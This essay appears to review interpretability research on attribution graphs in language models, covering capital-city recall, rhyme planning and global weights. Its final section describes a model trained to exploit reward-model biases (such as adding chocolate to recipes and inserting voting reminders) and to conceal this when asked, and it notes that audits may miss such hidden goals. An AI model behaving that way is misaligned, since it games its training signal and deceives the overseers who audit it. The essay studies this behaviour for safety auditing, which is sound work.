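With the attention patterns fixed, the contributions in step 3 are simple products:

contribution of feature s to feature t = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_st is the strength of the connection on this prompt. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with activation 2 and weight 1.5 contributes 3 to a "say Austin" feature. If a "capital" feature contributes 2 and an error node 0.5, the total input is 5.5.

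The corrected model gives exactly the original's output on this prompt, however poor the features are, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. The matching output is therefore no evidence that the graph is correct. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere. To test the graph, the researchers suppress or amplify features in the original model and check whether the output and the other features change as the graph predicts.

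These tests support the graphs only roughly. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When the researchers made the same change in the corrected and original models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over many layers. They typically tried several layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect. A successful intervention is therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

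Fixing the attention patterns can leave the most interesting part of the computation out of the graph. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that token, which is the step that an induction head performs. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless". The method that Franco and colleagues used to trace sentences about two people does explain attention.

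### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains two routes to this answer. In one, the model identifies the state and then recalls its capital. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". In the other, "Dallas" connects directly to "Austin", as it would if the model had memorised the whole association.

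Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by suppressing each group of features. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features, left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. They then traced the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found features for California. When they suppressed "Texas" in the original prompt and activated "California" instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Further swaps changed the answer as expected, though features for places that aren't US states had to be activated more strongly.

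The swaps work like interchange interventions, so they are good evidence for an intermediate step. But they all start from the sentence about Dallas, and the researchers report them as individual cases, with no success rate for a sample of cities. They appropriately conclude only that the model performs genuine two-step reasoning in this example, alongside a shortcut. The paper's introduction makes a broader claim, that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses several intermediate steps. Other examples in the paper show intermediate steps too, but chosen examples can't show how often this happens. The researchers also cite earlier studies in which two-step recall occurred in some cases but not others.

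*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) examined 100 questions of this form in Gemma-2-2B, an open model with two billion parameters. The intermediate step was a US state in fifty questions, one for each state, and a country in the other fifty. A language model grouped the features in each graph, and in 97 cases it produced a group for the right state or country. In two of the other three, a relevant feature was present but the grouping missed it, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such feature.

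Setting the features in these groups to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it, both for questions the model originally answered correctly and for those it got wrong. An intermediate step therefore seems to be common when Gemma-2-2B answers questions about capitals. The experiment doesn't show how much each answer also depends on a shortcut, and it didn't test Claude 3.5 Haiku. A fair test of whether that model "routinely" uses an intermediate step would swap the intermediate feature in a random sample of two-step questions on many subjects and count how often the answer changes to match.

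### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, so the model did not wait until the end of the second line to look for a rhyme.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model rewrote the line to end naturally in "habit". The same features also influenced the word "like", part of the comparison that leads up to "rabbit". In another test, they suppressed both candidate words and injected a feature for "green" at one position after another. Only the injection at the line break changed the final word.

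They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If each word in each poem counts as one trial, that is 35 successes out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 81%. They don't say how many poems they traced in full, but they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned.

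The 70% from the injections shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can usually write towards a word that someone else has chosen for it. Only the "about half" from the traced poems bears on whether it chooses such a word itself. Together, the two results support the claim that the model can plan a rhyme and sometimes does. The paper says the model "often" activates features for words that could end the next line, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

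### Looking for the plan in open models

In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for making attribution graphs of open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Several teams have since looked for rhyme planning in such models, using attribution graphs or other methods.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics. A model counted as planning only if it represented a word before writing it and this representation affected what it wrote. The larger models produced a rhyme more than half the time, but the researchers found little planning in the couplets, although planning improved with size in other tasks. Models can evidently rhyme fairly well without the mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues described, so a successful rhyme is weak evidence of a plan.

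In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) changed the rhyme by adding to a model's activations the average difference between activations for two rhyme families. This worked at the last word of the first line in every model they tested, but at the line break only in some, including Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used 1,200 couplets to train probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the rhyme from a model's activations. The probes did better at the line break than at the first word of the second line, and in Gemma-3 this advantage grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. Probes show that the activations contain information about the rhyme, but not that the model uses it.

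The largest of these tests, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), covered 8,640 generated lines and 444 pairs of rhymes in smaller open models and found no plan at the line break. Interventions there strongly affected the next word, but the effect disappeared before the rhyme. Patching activations directly, without any features, gave the same result, so a poor set of features is unlikely to explain it. The tested models seem to determine the rhyme only when they reach it.

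The same experiments also weaken one argument for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In all 247 pairs where the researchers could detect an effect, steering worked at a single position, just as it had for "rabbit" and "green". But the position was the same whatever they injected. It was where the model was easiest to influence, so a single effective position does not show that a plan is stored there.

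These negative results show that "language models plan their rhymes" is too broad, but they don't refute the original finding. The paper estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times as large as the models it tested, and three of the other studies found that signs of planning increase with model size. Only tests on more poems by Claude 3.5 Haiku can show whether it plans its rhymes in most of them.

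### The prompts that gave no account

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples as success cases, "existence proofs" and a biased sample. They suspect similar mechanisms operate beyond these examples but say they can't guarantee it.

Suppose researchers trace 100 prompts, get a satisfying account of 25, and find an intermediate step in 20 of those. The number of prompts with an intermediate step could be anything from 20 to 95, since nobody knows what happens on the other 75. Tracing more prompts would not narrow this range unless the share of successful traces also rose.

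The researchers can't assume that the other 75 resemble the 25, because the method's failures are related to the mechanism being traced. A graph explains little when the important step is the model's choice of where to attend. Unusual inputs also cause problems. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malicious software, using scrambled capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse. The method works better on ordinary text and on computations that run through MLP blocks.

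Lindsey and colleagues guarded against a different kind of selection by choosing their labels and groups of features before they saw the results of the interventions, which makes it harder to fit an explanation to the results afterwards. The prompts may still be unrepresentative, because the researchers chose which cases to validate after seeing that their graphs were interesting.

### Comparing many graphs

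Researchers can go beyond single prompts by tracing many and looking for what recurs. Tracing is automatic, but labelling and grouping the features in one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Several teams have automated this step. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by their connections to the input and output. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. Patel and colleagues give a language model short descriptions of the features and ask it to sort them, which costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one.

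Patel and colleagues compared their automatic groups of features with groups made by people on 15 graphs. Another language model read a description of each group and tried to pick out its member from ten features. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups of roughly the same size as the human ones, and 67% for the human groups. This shows that the automatic groups are easy to describe, but not that their members work together in the model. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture known structure.

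Patel and colleagues also traced 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. A language model rated how interesting the graphs were, the researchers reviewed the top ten, and two seemed worth reporting. In one, Gemma-2-2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so the model could have used the river features only to predict "Fork".

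A search like this finds hypotheses, but its success rate doesn't measure how common a mechanism is, because "interesting" is not a property of the mechanism. The 100 questions about capitals are more informative because the researchers chose the questions and the expected intermediate step in advance, so a missing step counted against the hypothesis.

Comparing graphs also requires a way to tell whether two features are the same. Large transcoders tend to split one concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. In another example, the model gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs seemed to share some groups of features. Of the 27 features in those groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs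 after pruning.

For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues say that the generality they can detect is a lower bound. Two prompts may use the same mechanism through different features, much as the copying circuits did through different edges. Grouping features into supernodes reveals such similarities, but a person or language model has to decide which features belong together, and a broad enough label would make almost any two graphs look alike. Moving a whole group from one prompt to another and checking its effect is a better test than comparing labels. Lindsey and colleagues did this with features for "antonym" and "synonym" taken from English prompts, and the model switched from an antonym to a synonym in all three languages.

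### Reading connections from the weights

Researchers could avoid sampling prompts altogether if they could read the connections between features from the transcoder's parameters. Part of the connection between two features is the same on every input. Each feature has an input vector, which determines what activates it, and output vectors, which it adds to the residual stream. The constant part of the connection from s to t, called the virtual weight, is

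V_st = (sum of the output vectors of s for the layers before t) · (input vector of t)

Ameisen and colleagues call such input-independent connections global weights. If these weights were easy to interpret, a researcher could list everything that activates "say Austin" without running any prompts.

The main obstacle is interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap, and nearly every pair of features has some connection. Many strong connections join features that are never active together. In an invented example, a feature for knitting patterns has a virtual weight of 3 to "say Austin", compared with 1 for "Texas". If no text in the data activates both the knitting feature and "say Austin", the larger weight has no effect on that data, but ranking the weights by size would still put knitting first.

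Ameisen and colleagues reduce interference by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how active s is when t is active:

adjusted weight = V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where a_s and a_t are the activations and E is the average over a dataset. The knitting connection becomes zero because the product a_s a_t is always zero. For "Texas", if the fraction is 0.5, the adjusted weight is 0.5. For a feature that promotes names of games, many more of the strongest connections made sense after this adjustment.

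The virtual weight is the same for every input, but the adjusted weight depends on the text in the dataset, so it can't support the same claims. A strange prompt that activated both the knitting and "say Austin" features could make the discarded connection active, and a claim about all inputs would be most useful for such prompts. The adjustment also tends to hide inhibition. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so the adjusted weight is close to zero even though the connection matters.

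Global weights are easier to interpret in a restricted domain. For sums of two numbers below 100, the researchers could check every feature on all 10,000 prompts, and most of the connections between the relevant features were interpretable. For instance, features for several pairs of last digits all feed into features for answers ending in 5. For most other behaviour, the researchers found the global weights difficult to understand.

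Even perfectly clear global weights would leave out connections that pass through attention, such as those that carry information from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence. They would also describe the transcoder, not necessarily the original model. Ameisen and colleagues consider globally valid units and connections the ultimate goal of circuit research, but say their own graphs are only locally valid.

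### Auditing a model with a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also tried the method on a problem that resembles a safety assessment. Researchers had trained a model to exploit fictional biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One such bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model had also learned not to reveal, when asked, that it was exploiting these biases.

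They found a feature that represents these biases and tested it on 100 short questions and statements. The feature was active in all 100 when each was formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant, but in only one without that formatting. This supports a general claim much better than a single graph does, because the unformatted text served as a control and any of the 100 conversations could have been an exception. The result suggests that the concept is active in nearly all short conversations with this model, but not that it influences every answer.

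The researchers traced three responses to examine how reward-model biases influenced them. In one, the model listed law schools and then abruptly told the user to call the emergency services or vote, because it had learned that reward models favour such reminders. Of 50 sampled continuations, 42% mentioned emergency calls and 56% mentioned voting. After the researchers suppressed the features for reward-model biases, these figures fell to 6% and 0%. Suppressing these features also reduced the probability that the model would add an unrequested verse about its own poem from about 48% to 12%.

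In the third response, the model named "Chocolate" as the best ingredient in a soup. Unlike in the first two responses, most of the support for this answer came from cooking features that don't depend on the features for reward-model biases. Training had apparently built a direct link between recipes and chocolate. The bias features still contributed, since suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". If the researchers had traced only the first two responses, they could have concluded that one mechanism produces all of the model's biased answers.

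The audit was also easier than a real one because the researchers knew what the model had been trained to do. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would be quite likely to miss an important computation in a real assessment. They say that finding nothing wrong should only slightly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous. Barez and colleagues also find it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the failures that matter most for safety.

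A single graph can therefore be more useful for showing that a model has a hidden motive than for ruling one out. If a hidden motive appears on one prompt and interventions confirm its effect, the auditor has established that the model has it. To rule one out, the auditor would need to know what the model does on every untraced prompt and on the three quarters of traced prompts where the graph gives no satisfying explanation.
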